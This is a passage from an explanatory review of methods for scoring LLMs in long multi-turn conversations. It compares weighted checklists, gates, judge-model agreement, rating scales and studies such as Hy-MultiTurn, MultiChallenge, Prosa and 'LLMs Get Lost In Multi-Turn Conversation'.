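Weights help less than one might expect when there are many criteria, because a response can fail an essential one and still keep most of its score. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 expert-written lists of weighted criteria for professional and command-line tasks. In the worst case, where a response failed only the essential criterion with the smallest weight, it kept 95% of the score on average.

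They also found that 10 of the 48 lists they could test gave more weight to less essential criteria. This evidence is limited because five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential. Some of the ten negative correlations could also be due to chance, since lists like these have a small number of criteria. Still, the average correlation between weight and importance was only 0.195, so expert-chosen weights don't seem very dependable.

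Gates avoid the problem, but they give the memorandum with the prawn soup the same zero as a blank page, so a gated score no longer shows how much of the task the model got right. If the grader wrongly fails a response on a gate, the response also loses all its points rather than the points for one item. Gates make most sense for a few mistakes that would leave the rest of the response useless or dangerous.

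### Hy-MultiTurn

Ye and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University built Hy-MultiTurn, a Chinese-language benchmark that combines weights, gates and rule-based checks. Its 209 tasks have 6,317 scoring items, or about 30 each. The researchers studied failed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, identified six types of failure, and wrote new conversations to test for each one.

The designers first wrote a short version of each conversation that contained only the relevant turns, then fixed the correct answer and the scoring items. They then added between 5 and more than 40 irrelevant turns, none of which could change the answer. In a task about livestreaming, for example, the user mentions early on that they are in seventh grade, so no later turn could suggest that they are an adult. Because the answer is fixed first, the designers can't adjust it after seeing how models handle the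 long version.

It doesn't make the tasks representative, however. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly for their difficulty and for how well they separated models, so the absolute scores depend on how hard they wanted the set to be.

The six types use different scoring. The last two columns give GPT-5.5's weighted score and the range over 22 configurations (17 models, five of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning):

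| Failure type | What the model must do | Items per task | Gate | GPT-5.5 | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint memory | Apply a fact the user mentioned in passing | 6–14 | Yes | 71.2% | 19.2–71.2% |
| Precise execution | Follow dozens of accumulated and revised rules | 22–92 | No | 86.2% | 58.4–87.4% |
| Constraint synthesis | Use the latest value of everything the user revised | 9–62 | No | 84.9% | 19.6–90.0% |
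| Object localisation | Pick out the objects that fit several conditions | 24–176 | No | 90.7% | 44.4–95.2% |
| Action suppression | Hold back when the conditions for acting don't hold | 6–7 | Yes | 60.9% | 49.8–64.8% |
| Reference resolution | Work out what a vague "it" refers to | 3–5 | Yes | 69.0% | 20.8–78.0% |

The cat owner's request for flowers falls under constraint memory. Its gate requires a list with no flowers poisonous to cats, which is harder than leaving out lilies. In a pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 retained the detail about the cat and identified lilies as toxic, but it recommended other toxic flowers. Such a response scores zero even if its advice on watering is excellent.

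A program scores the precise-execution tasks, and three judge models decide the items for the other types. In one precise-execution task, the user wants an official notice about food safety. The title must have 21 or 23 characters, the very common character 的 may appear at most seven times, and the word for "responsibility" must appear exactly three times, each in a different paragraph. A program can count these exactly, but it first has to find the title and the paragraphs, so Ye and colleagues tell models which headers and separators to use.

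They also tested the program by giving it answers that should get full marks, changing individual details to see whether the right items failed, and looking for correct answers that it had marked wrong. Rule-based checks are also common in agent benchmarks. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), for instance, checks the orders, calendar entries and account balances that an agent leaves behind.

#### Results

GPT-5.5 came first with a weighted score of 77.2%, but its strict accuracy, the share of responses that met every requirement, was only 41.1%. No other configuration reached 40%. Ye and colleagues use the weighted score to rank models and strict accuracy to show how often a user could rely on a response as it stands. This seems right, since one outdated price can make a pricing plan unusable even if the other details are correct.

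The gap between the two scores is large, but it would be much larger if failures were independent. Even a model that passed 90% of items would then get a 30-item task fully right only about 4% of the time. GPT-5.5's mistakes must be concentrated in certain tasks, partly because the tasks vary so much in length and difficulty.

GPT-5.5's scores also vary a lot by failure type, from 60.9% on action suppression to 90.7% on object localisation. Some of this spread comes from the scoring rules. GPT-5.5 averages 67% on the three types with gates and 87% on the three without. Tasks with gates may well be harder, but failing a gate also cancels credit that the other types would keep. Without ungated scores for the same responses, we can't tell how much of the 20-point difference comes from the gates. Comparing models within one type is safer. GPT-5.5 leads only on constraint memory, while Grok 4.5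 leads on three other types despite scoring 48.9% on constraint memory.

Ye and colleagues score each task and then average across tasks. Pooling all the scoring items instead would have changed the result considerably. The three gated types make up half of the tasks but at most 14% of the items, so pooling would reduce their weight to that level. Judging from GPT-5.5's scores by type, this would raise its overall result to somewhere in the mid-80s. Reference resolution, with 35 tasks of at most five items each, would barely affect the score.

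Four of the 22 configurations are versions of Tencent's own Hy3, so the company is ranking itself against its competitors. The researchers hid model identities when they selected tasks, and the best version of Hy3 came only eighth, with 67.2%, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But the choice of measure helps Hy3 a little, because ranking by strict accuracy would put that version tenth, with 24.4%, behind Kimi K2.6 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. Ye and colleagues point out that Hy3 has the largest gap between the two scores of any configuration, and say that it often gets the main idea without completing every detail.

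### How checkpoints go wrong

All of these formulas assume that the checkpoints are good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checkpoint lists, concludes that a list below a certain quality is worse than having no list. It focuses mainly on lists written by language models, but people make the same kinds of mistakes.

#### Omitted requirements

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) states that an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". Suppose the Phuket memorandum has a safe food section but gives its budget in yen, left over from the plan for Hokkaido. It would now score 100% on the illustrative checkpoints, because they require a budget but don't specify its currency. Strict accuracy would also be 100%, so "fully correct" means only that the response met every criterion the designer thought to include.

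Tkachenko and colleagues look for such gaps by asking a language model to write a response that meets every criterion on the list. A second model, which sees only the task and the response, then identifies what is still missing, and the system turns relevant omissions into new criteria. This would probably catch a budget in yen. It's less likely to catch a requirement that depends on a remark from 20 turns earlier, since the reviewing model may miss the same remark as the models under test. For long conversations, comparing the list with a record of the final state, as Ye and colleagues did, seems more reliable.

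#### Overlapping items

One InFoBench instruction asks for ten hotel reviews followed by a two-sentence summary. Three of the eight questions used to score the response are about the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. A response that omits the summary fails all three and loses 37.5% of the score. A response that omits the required label at the start of each review loses 12.5%.

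*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes a rule to avoid counting the same error twice: each factual claim appears in exactly one criterion. This prevents repeated questions but doesn't account for facts that depend on each other. In the software pricing task, the annual price is twelve times the monthly fee, less a discount. A model that uses an old monthly fee will also get the annual price wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct. A designer could accept any annual price that is consistent with the model's monthly fee, but then a wrong price would pass. Counting the error twice is probably the lesser problem here, since the customer would see two wrong prices.

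#### Easy items

The same InFoBench instruction also includes the question "Does the generated text include hotel reviews?", which almost any model will pass. Questions like this raise every model's score. If every response passes the same four of five checkpoints and 30% of responses pass the fifth, the pass rate is 86%, but strict accuracy is only 30%. A high average may therefore mainly reflect a large number of easy questions.

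Easy items don't usually affect the ranking, because they add the same amount to every model's score. They do shrink the differences between models, which is why some researchers remove them. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, a benchmark of 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, started with 12,920 criteria written by GPT-5.2. They tested 16 models and removed four kinds of criterion:

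- those that every model passed
- those that every model failed
- those that the two best models failed and the worst model passed
- those on which the judge's decision changed when they repeated the test

This removed 34.9% of the criteria and increased the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points. Malaquias Junior and colleagues say this made the benchmark better at separating models, but most of the increase may be arithmetic. If every removed criterion had been one that all the models passed or all failed, the gaps would have grown by 54% just because the total was smaller, and the scores would have contained no new information about how the models compare.

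Filtering by results would also remove any safety requirement that all 16 models meet today, so a later model that broke it would lose no points. The third rule could hide real weaknesses of strong models, such as writing far more than the user asked for. It's probably better to keep such items and report them separately.

#### Harmful additions

Most checkpoints test whether something required is present and correct, so harmful content elsewhere in the response may not lower the score. If the Phuket memorandum passed all five checkpoints but also included advice to save space by leaving the family's allergy medication at home, it would still score 100%.

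Some lists include criteria with negative weights, which subtract points when a response contains something bad, but the designer has to anticipate each fault. A general question such as "Is the response free of harmful advice?" covers more, but graders may disagree about what counts. Qin and colleagues had this problem with the word "helpful" in one of their easy instructions.

Tkachenko and colleagues try to find likely harms by having a model write deliberately bad responses that the current criteria might miss. A reviewer identifies the defects, and the system adds criteria for the relevant ones. This method can only find defects that the model writes into its responses.

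Action suppression in Hy-MultiTurn is easier to score because the test is designed to catch the harmful addition. In one task, a drug company's rules allow staff to quarantine a batch only after a formal trigger, such as a signed order from the head of quality. No trigger has occurred, but the user asks for a table of quarantine actions anyway. Some models correctly state that there is no quarantine for now but then list the actions in a notes column. Ye and colleagues anticipated this, so such responses fail the gate.

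## Checkpoints compared with a judge model's overall score

In most of the benchmarks described so far, a judge model also decides whether each checkpoint is met. For NTM, Hu and colleagues used human annotators together with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hy-MultiTurn also relies mostly on judge models. So benchmarks that replace overall scores with checkpoints usually still use a judge model, but give it a different question to answer.

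A judge scoring the Phuket memorandum from 1 to 10 has to work out from 15 turns what the user now wants, notice the seafood allergy, look for dishes that conflict with it, and decide how many points to deduct for a prawn soup. A judge given the checkpoint "Is every recommended dish free of fish and shellfish?" only has to check the dishes, because whoever wrote the checkpoint has already done the other steps.

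### MultiChallenge's grading experiment

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues measured how much this helps. Human raters had graded the responses of six models to MultiChallenge's 273 conversations, or about 1,600 responses. The researchers then had judge models grade them in two ways. In the baseline, the judge read the whole conversation and received general criteria for passing or failing that type of challenge. In the other condition, it answered the single yes/no question that a person had prepared for that conversation. The judge's verdicts agreed with those of the human raters this often:

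| Type of challenge | Whole conversation, general criteria | One prepared question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-coherence | 31.05% | 94.12% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 31.82% | 94.85% |
| Inference memory | 37.53% | 94.62% |
| Instruction retention | 44.44% | 92.26% |
| Overall | 37.33% | 93.95% |

(The prose of the paper gives slightly different overall figures, 36.01% and 93.91%.)

The baseline is even worse than it looks, because the human raters failed about 77% of the responses. A judge that failed every response without reading it would therefore have agreed with them about 77% of the time. If 37.33% is the percentage of verdicts that matched, the judge must have passed at least half of the responses that the raters failed, and reversing all its verdicts would have made it more accurate.

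Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that the judges shared the weaknesses of the models they graded. All the leading models scored below 50% on MultiChallenge at the time, and a model that overlooks the nut allergy when writing dessert recipes will probably overlook it when grading them. The prepared question avoids this problem because a person has already found the allergy and turned it into a question about nuts, which the judge can answer from the final response alone.

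A judge model can therefore also grade tasks it often fails. The public leaderboard for the benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues now uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, although that model scores only 53.62% there.

The prepared questions also gave accurate average scores. For each of the six models, the judge's average was within 1.6 percentage points of the human raters' average, and both ranked the models in the same order.

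The experiment has some important limits, though:

- The baseline was a pass/fail verdict, not a score from 1 to 10. A judge might overlook the same allergy when giving a 1-to-10 score, but the experiment didn't test this.
- The two conditions differed in more than one way. The prepared question was more specific, and it also spared the judge from reading the conversation. A third condition, with both the conversation and the prepared question, would have helped separate these effects.
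- Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose prepared question was too hard for current models to judge. This was sensible for a benchmark, but it makes 93.95% an optimistic estimate for checkpoints in general.
- The judges were GPT-4o and Claude models of that period. The best model on the leaderboard, Muse Spark, had reached 75.52% by spring 2026, so a current judge would probably do much better than 37% with the whole conversation.

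### Agreement with people and agreement among judges

Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same, as the 77% above shows. Kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. In MultiChallenge, people and the judge with prepared questions each passed about 23% of responses, so *p*ₑ is about 0.64 and kappa is still high, at about 0.83.

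Hu and colleagues report an even higher kappa of 0.96 between judge models and human labels on NTM. At NTM's pass rates, this would mean that the judges and humans gave the same verdict on 98% or 99% of checkpoints. That's possible if the checkpoints are very clear, but the figure is hard to assess because the paper doesn't give the number of checkpoints compared, the number of annotators or how often the annotators agreed with each other. It's also unclear whether 0.96 applies to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two combined. The phrase "as high as 0.96" could even mean that it was the best of several results.

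Hu and colleagues also say that checkpoints are a more robust measure than a judge model's scores alone. This is plausible, but they don't report overall scores for the same responses, so NTM provides no evidence for this.

In Ye and colleagues' check of Hy-MultiTurn, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each used notes on edge cases and judged one item at a time so that the verdict on one item wouldn't influence the next. Over 77,481 item decisions, pairs of judges agreed 94.1% of the time on average, and kappa for the three was 0.835. Agreement was highest on object localisation (0.865) and between 0.77 and 0.79 on constraint synthesis, action suppression and reference resolution.

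The judges still differed in how lenient they were. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 3 to 4 points higher than the others, and Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 8.7 points depending on the judge, more than the 6.4 points between first and seventh place on the benchmark. The rankings changed much less because a lenient judge tends to raise every model's score. Ye and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured models from their own family and found an average advantage of only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

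But agreement among the judges doesn't show that they agree with people, because all three models can make the same mistake. If a list of flowers for the cat owner includes a less familiar toxic species that the checkpoint doesn't name, all three judges might pass the list.

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents review proposed software designs, measures how often judge models from late 2026 agree with each other and with people. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each decide every yes/no criterion three times. The nine verdicts had a kappa of 0.836, almost the same as in Hy-MultiTurn, though repeated runs of the same model will have raised this somewhat. Two people also graded 852 criteria independently. They agreed with each other on 89.6%, and a single judge verdict agreed with a person's on 89.9%.

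The judges agreed with each other 94.1% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. The two people disagreed with each other just as often as the judges disagreed with them, so the judges' lower agreement with people doesn't make them worse graders. On the 763 criteria where the two people agreed, the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 95.8% of the time.

A judge model did fall short of human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. On 200 yes/no decisions, two reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, while the judge agreed with them 89.5% and 87.0% of the time. Its most common mistake was to pass a criterion that people had failed. Such leniency matters more for strict accuracy and gates than for an average pass rate, because a single wrong pass can make a failed task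 count as perfect.

These are the kappas side by side:

| Benchmark | Judges with each other | Judges with people | People with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiChallenge | Not reported | About 0.83 (calculated above) | Not reported |
| NTM | Not reported | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Hy-MultiTurn | 0.835 | Not reported | Not reported |
| *SLR-Eval* | 0.836 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Not applicable (one judge) | 0.69 and 0.64 | 0.82 |

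NTM's 0.96 is higher than the agreement between two people in either of the benchmarks that measured human agreement. Travel plans may well be easier to check than software designs, but a result this good needs more detail to be convincing.

Kappas from different benchmarks are only roughly comparable, since they depend on how varied the verdicts are. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, the judge and human raters gave exactly the same rating to 86.7% of 30 dialogues for one version of a model, yet kappa was only 0.19. For another version, they agreed on 70% of dialogues and kappa was 0.57. Kappa was lower for the first version because people had rated almost all the dialogues highly, which left little variation for the judge to match.

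### Yes/no, partial credit or a scale

A checkpoint could also allow partial credit. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested this on long research reports by AI agents, using 2,593 human-written criteria. Nine people and three judge models marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers then converted these marks to yes/no verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages how well the judge matches people on each possible verdict. Macro F1 was higher for yes/no verdicts (0.72 to 0.76) than for three levels (0.53 to 0.57).

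Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart. They may be right about the ambiguity, but much of the 20-point difference comes from having two verdicts instead of three. Merging two of the verdicts removes every disagreement between them. Random guessing would also score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three, a 17-point difference. The comparison also doesn't show how people or judges would decide without a middle option, because nobody in it graded on a yes/no basis.

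The extra level lowered agreement much less in *SLR-Eval*, where kappa was 0.836 for yes/no verdicts and 0.819 with three levels. The third verdict there was that a response contradicted the criterion, which is fairly definite. "Partially satisfied" is vaguer, because one grader may see partial success where another sees failure. This suggests that the meaning of the third level matters more than the number of levels.

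The wording of the criteria also mattered a lot. Adding short examples raised yes/no agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points, possibly because the new criteria no longer measured quite the same thing as the ones people had graded. Changing the judge made a difference of at most about 4 points. Benchmark designers who focus on choosing the best judge should probably put more of that effort into the criteria.

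#### Evidence in favour of a 0-to-5 scale

The best evidence on rating scales comes from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026). Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxicity, sentence similarity and moral choices. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average model scores, which is 1 when the scores match exactly, was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

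This is good agreement, and it is evidence against any general claim that judges can't give meaningful scores. It also suggests that the popular 1-to-10 format may be a poor choice. But the study did not include a yes/no scale, so it can't show that 0 to 5 is better than checkpoints.

Agreement also varied widely between tasks, which the overall result doesn't show. It was around 0.9 for sentence similarity, where the rater has a narrow question to answer. On MT-Bench, the only one of the six that tests multi-turn conversation, it was 0.517 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.570 on the 0-to-10 scale, the scale with the highest agreement on that benchmark. The average scores of people and models on MT-Bench were only about 0.4 points apart on the 0-to-5 scale, so the low correlation means that the judges were poor at telling which answers were better, not that their scores were generally far too high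 or too low.

The judge models also agreed with each other less than the human raters did on MT-Bench. The panel of six models had a reliability of 0.632, compared with 0.899 for the panel of 12 people. Part of this gap comes from panel size, since larger panels are more reliable. With the standard correction for size, six people would have reached about 0.82, still well above the models. The six models included GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, so newer judges may do better.

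### Prosa's comparison of the two methods

*Prosa* has the most direct comparison of overall scores and checkpoints. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, grade 16 models' responses to the same 1,000 chats. First the judges gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, using a method in which the judge can read a checklist for guidance. Then they decided each criterion separately. The table shows how similar the resulting rankings were:

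| Scoring method | Models with the same rank under the two judges that differed most | Average rank correlation between judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 7 of 16 | 0.986 |
| Separate criteria | 14 of 16 | 0.998 |
| Separate criteria after filtering | 16 of 16 | 1.000 |

When the judges gave overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges scored GPT-5.2 higher. This difference disappeared when they scored separate criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues conclude that splitting the judgement into separate criteria matters more than the choice of judge.

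The improvement seems real, but 7 of 16 makes the overall scores sound less stable than they were. A rank correlation of 0.986 means most disagreements were between neighbours in the ranking. Ye and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.98 between their judges and describe the rankings as nearly invariant. With their 22 configurations, the correlation would stay above 0.98 even if second and third place swapped, fourth and fifth swapped, and so on down the list. The two papers therefore use similar correlations to support opposite conclusions about stability.

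The perfect result, 16 of 16, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed criteria partly based on how the same judges had graded the same 16 models, then measured agreement on the remaining criteria. Testing on new models would be fairer. The unfiltered result, 14 of 16, is a better estimate of what separate criteria achieve.

Agreement between judges doesn't make a ranking correct, and *Prosa* doesn't compare its judges with human graders. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three reference responses, including one of its own, and then came first under every judge. It may have been the best model, but if its criteria favoured its own way of answering, all three judges' scores would reflect that preference. Checkpoints can move bias from the judge into the questions, and comparing judges won't reveal it there.

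*Prosa*'s conversations are also short, averaging two user messages. Separate criteria might help more in long conversations, because a judge model giving one overall score has more to miss, but these results can't show whether they do.

### Giving the overall judge a checklist

A judge can also use a checklist and still give a single verdict. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judge models with checklists that GPT-4o wrote using six methods. The judge went through the checklist and then either chose the better of two responses or scored a single response from 1 to 5. The paper also tested using checklists only for cases where the judge gave inconsistent verdicts without one. This selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations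 of judge and checklist method when the judge chose between two responses, and in none of them when it scored a single response.

*Judge Anything* (2025), a study of judging tasks with images and other media, found roughly the reverse. Checklists improved direct scores but didn't help, and sometimes harmed, comparisons between two responses. Both results may be right, because the tasks are so different.

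The null result for direct scores is also fairly weak. It covers 250 responses, and the human ratings used as the standard didn't agree very well with each other (reported correlations of 0.353 on the easy set and 0.519 on the hard one), so even an excellent judge would have trouble matching them. The checklists were also machine-written, and no single method of writing them worked best for every judge.

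Neither study tests the main advantage of checkpoints in a long conversation. A checklist for a self-contained question mostly states what the judge could work out from the question. In MultiChallenge, the prepared question supplies a fact that the judge would otherwise have to find in the history and recognise as relevant. That is the hardest part of the task, so it's not surprising that a machine-written checklist helps less than the prepared question.

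### Judges that read long conversations

A judge that has to read the whole conversation could give worse verdicts as the conversation gets longer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) warns that judges can lose material from the middle of conversations that exceed the context window. However, the paper cites other research for this claim, and NTM's conversations are much shorter than the context window.

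*MindEval* (2025), a benchmark in which models talk to simulated mental health patients, shows why the effect of conversation length is hard to measure. Scores fell considerably when conversations went from 20 turns to 40. The models may have given worse support as the conversations went on, but the judge also had twice as many turns to read, which could have affected its scoring. An overall score doesn't show which of these caused the drop. Changing both the judge and the simulated patient left the models' ranking similar but shifted their scores.

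The judges in Hy-MultiTurn received the full history, up to 76 turns, and still agreed with each other on most items, which is somewhat encouraging. They probably agreed because each item states the correct value, so a judge that skims over turn 30 can still check whether the response has the right price. A judge that had to work out the final price itself would face the same task as the model being tested.

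### What overall scores still pick up

A memo could pass every checkpoint and still be unpleasant to read. It might repeat the visa rules in three places, lecture the parents about flying with children, or jump between days so often that the plan is hard to follow. A reader would notice these problems at once, and an overall score gives a judge some way to record them.

Overall judgements can also catch errors that nobody anticipated. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare whole responses, it gave a short reason for each score. One reason was that a response "claims 348TB instead of ~148TB", a mistake that a benchmark designer would have been unlikely to write a checkpoint for. GPT-5's verdicts mostly matched those of the researcher who checked them, so overall judgements of multi-turn chats can work well. However, those conversations had at most ten turns, and choosing the better of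 two responses is easier than scoring one on its own.

Yes/no questions can still test some of these qualities. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes software for writing and applying checklists, compared checklist pass rates with expert ratings of 100 summaries. The correlation reached 0.819 for fluency and 0.835 for factual consistency with the source. So checkpoints can cover more than hard facts, but the designer has to know which qualities to ask about.

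For a long conversation, it makes sense to use checkpoints for everything that has a right answer, such as the current destination, the allergy or the latest price, and to use an overall score for readability and tone. The judge model should receive a short record of what the user wanted by the end, so that it doesn't have to work this out from the history.

It's better to report the checkpoint results and the judge's overall score separately than to average them, because good style shouldn't make up for a dangerous dish. The most useful responses to read by hand are those where the two disagree. If a response passes every checkpoint but gets a low overall score, it may have a fault that the checkpoints should have covered, or the judge may have scored it down only for its style. If a response gets a high overall score but fails a checkpoint, it may be a polished plan based on something the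 user changed ten turns ago, or a good plan that failed because the checkpoint was badly worded.

An overall preference may be enough for a quick comparison of creative writing or casual chat. Writing checkpoints for every conversation takes a lot of work, and there may be no particular fact the response has to get right.

### When the grader changes

Checkpoint scores still depend on the questions and on the judge model that answers them. On February 3, 2026, Scale Labs changed both on the leaderboard for the benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge and revised the questions for 54 of the 273 tasks to make them clearer and improve the judge's accuracy. These changes could alter a model's score even if its responses stayed the same.

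The leaderboard doesn't show how much the revised questions changed the scores. If they reversed the verdict on every revised task in the same direction, a score would change by almost 20 points, but the real effect was presumably much smaller. The top score rose from 41.4% in early 2025 to 75.52% in spring 2026. The revised questions alone can't explain a rise that large, and most of it is very likely real progress. Small differences between scores from before and after the revision are much harder to interpret. First and third place on the leaderboard are 6.3 points apart, less than the 8.7 points by which one model's score varied between judges on Hy-MultiTurn.

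On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.02% without extended thinking and 37.15% with the maximum amount, while GPT-5.1 scored 12 points higher with thinking than without. Extra thinking may have hurt Claude's answers, but truncated responses or a grading problem could also explain a gap that large. Someone would have to read the failed responses to find out.

The revision was still right, because keeping unclear questions would have preserved their errors. To compare models across such a change, researchers can save the old responses and grade them again with the new judge and questions. Any difference between a response's old and new scores then comes from the change in grading, apart from random variation in the judge's verdicts.

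## What a benchmark score says about reliability in long conversations

An assistant is reliable at a kind of conversation if it handles it correctly almost every time. Most benchmark scores instead measure average success, often from a single run of each conversation.

Suppose Model A and Model B both succeed in 80% of conversations. Model A always succeeds in the same 80% and always fails in the rest, while Model B has an 80% chance in every conversation. The two models look the same if researchers run each conversation once. If they run each one five times, Model A gets 80% of them right all five times and Model B only 33% (0.8⁵). Retrying a failed conversation with Model A doesn't help, but users can learn which requests to avoid. With Model B, a second attempt usually works, if the user notices that the first one failed.

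### One request, given in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (released in 2025, published at ICLR 2026). From existing single-turn benchmarks, they took 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving maths word problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They then split each instruction into pieces and gave a model at most one piece per turn.

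In one of the maths problems, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The model has to work out his profit. In the split version, the user starts by saying that a friend has sold his home and asking how much profit he made. The price, the repairs and the increase in value follow in later messages.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and chose which piece to reveal next, for instance to answer a question from the model under test. That model was not told that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. Only its best attempt counted, so wrong answers before a correct one did not lower its score.

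The researchers compared giving the model an instruction in pieces over several turns with giving it the original instruction in one message. To control for the rewording, they also put all the pieces into one message as a list. They tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each instruction ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. With the list, scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so splitting it lost little information. When the pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by 39% on average.

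The 39% is a relative drop. In the detailed results, the average score is about 67 out of 100 with the original instruction and 40 with the pieces spread over turns. (The paper's introduction gives 90% and 65% instead, which would be a drop of only 28%.)

Laban and colleagues then divided the drop into lost ability and greater variation between runs. For the ten scores a model gets on one instruction, they define:

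- average performance as the mean of the scores
- aptitude as the 90th percentile, roughly how well the model does in its best runs
- unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, roughly the gap between its best and worst runs

These are the averages over the 15 models:

| Measure | Original instruction | Pieces over several turns | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aptitude (90th percentile) | 76.2 | 64.5 | −15% |
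| 10th percentile | 52.7 | 14.6 | −72% |
| Unreliability | 23.5 | 49.9 | +112% |

Scores fell much more in the worst runs than in the best ones. For GPT-4.1, which also did best on NTM with the full history, the highest score fell from 82 to 71 and the lowest from 68 to 24.

The division into ability and reliability is cruder than it looks, however, because four of the six tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. With ten runs and the most common way of calculating percentiles, any instruction that a model gets right two to eight times scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A model could drop from eight right answers to two without changing either score. If it dropped from ten to two, its aptitude would stay at 100 and the entire loss would count as unreliability. So "a minor loss in aptitude" can include tasks that the model now gets right only one time in five. The finding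 that results vary much more between runs doesn't depend on this, and it matters more to users.

Unreliability in the split conversations was still about 30 points even at the setting meant to make the models' output as repeatable as possible, because a small early difference can change the rest of a conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that answer when the missing details arrive. The researchers advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

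Reliability can fall even in a short conversation. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 when it was split into two pieces and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there are at least two. That seems a bit strong for GPT-4o, although the first split caused the largest increase.

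### Objections to the experiment

In these conversations, the user wants one thing throughout, supplies every necessary detail by the last turn, and never changes the subject. In NTM's family trip, most messages are sensible requests on their own, and the difficulty comes from what the user changes later. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate how a model does in ordinary use by reducing its NTM score by 39%.

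Laban and colleagues say much the same, describing the experiment as a stress test of incomplete requests rather than a measurement of conversations with real users. They think it probably underestimates how often models get lost in real conversations, since people misunderstand things, get frustrated and may never supply the missing detail. The experiment could also overestimate how often this happens. A person who sees a wrong profit figure will often object, which gives the model a chance to recover, while the simulated user may mention the repairs without objecting.

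Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user means. Training rewards helpful answers over repeated questions, so it's reasonable for a model to guess. When the user then adds a detail to correct the guess, the model may take it as acceptance. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models won't fix this, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about how this particular user expresses things.

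Liu and colleagues add a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant answers. The mediator follows guidelines that another model derived from pairs of failed and successful attempts. One such guideline is to assume that a user who hasn't approved a solution is unhappy with it. They report that this method recovers much of the lost performance.

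The explanation is plausible for some of the failures but can't easily account for all of them. By the last turn, the conversation contains every piece of the instruction, and models did nearly as well with the pieces in one list as with the original instruction. Laban and colleagues also tried adding a final message that told the model its previous answers were wrong, repeated all the pieces and asked it to try again. Scores improved but stayed below those for a single message, which suggests that the earlier answers lower performance even when the user's intent is clear.

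The mediator's success doesn't settle the matter either, because the assistant receives only the rewritten instruction. The mediator therefore clarifies the request and removes the assistant's earlier replies at the same time. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues could give the assistant the rewritten instruction with its earlier replies still in place. They also describe the relative loss in the original results as about 60% for all models, but 61% is the average share of performance the models kept.

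Whatever the cause, newer models still have the problem. Liu and colleagues included GPT-5.2 in their tests, and in the experiments described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 performed substantially worse when a task arrived in pieces.

### Who writes the earlier replies

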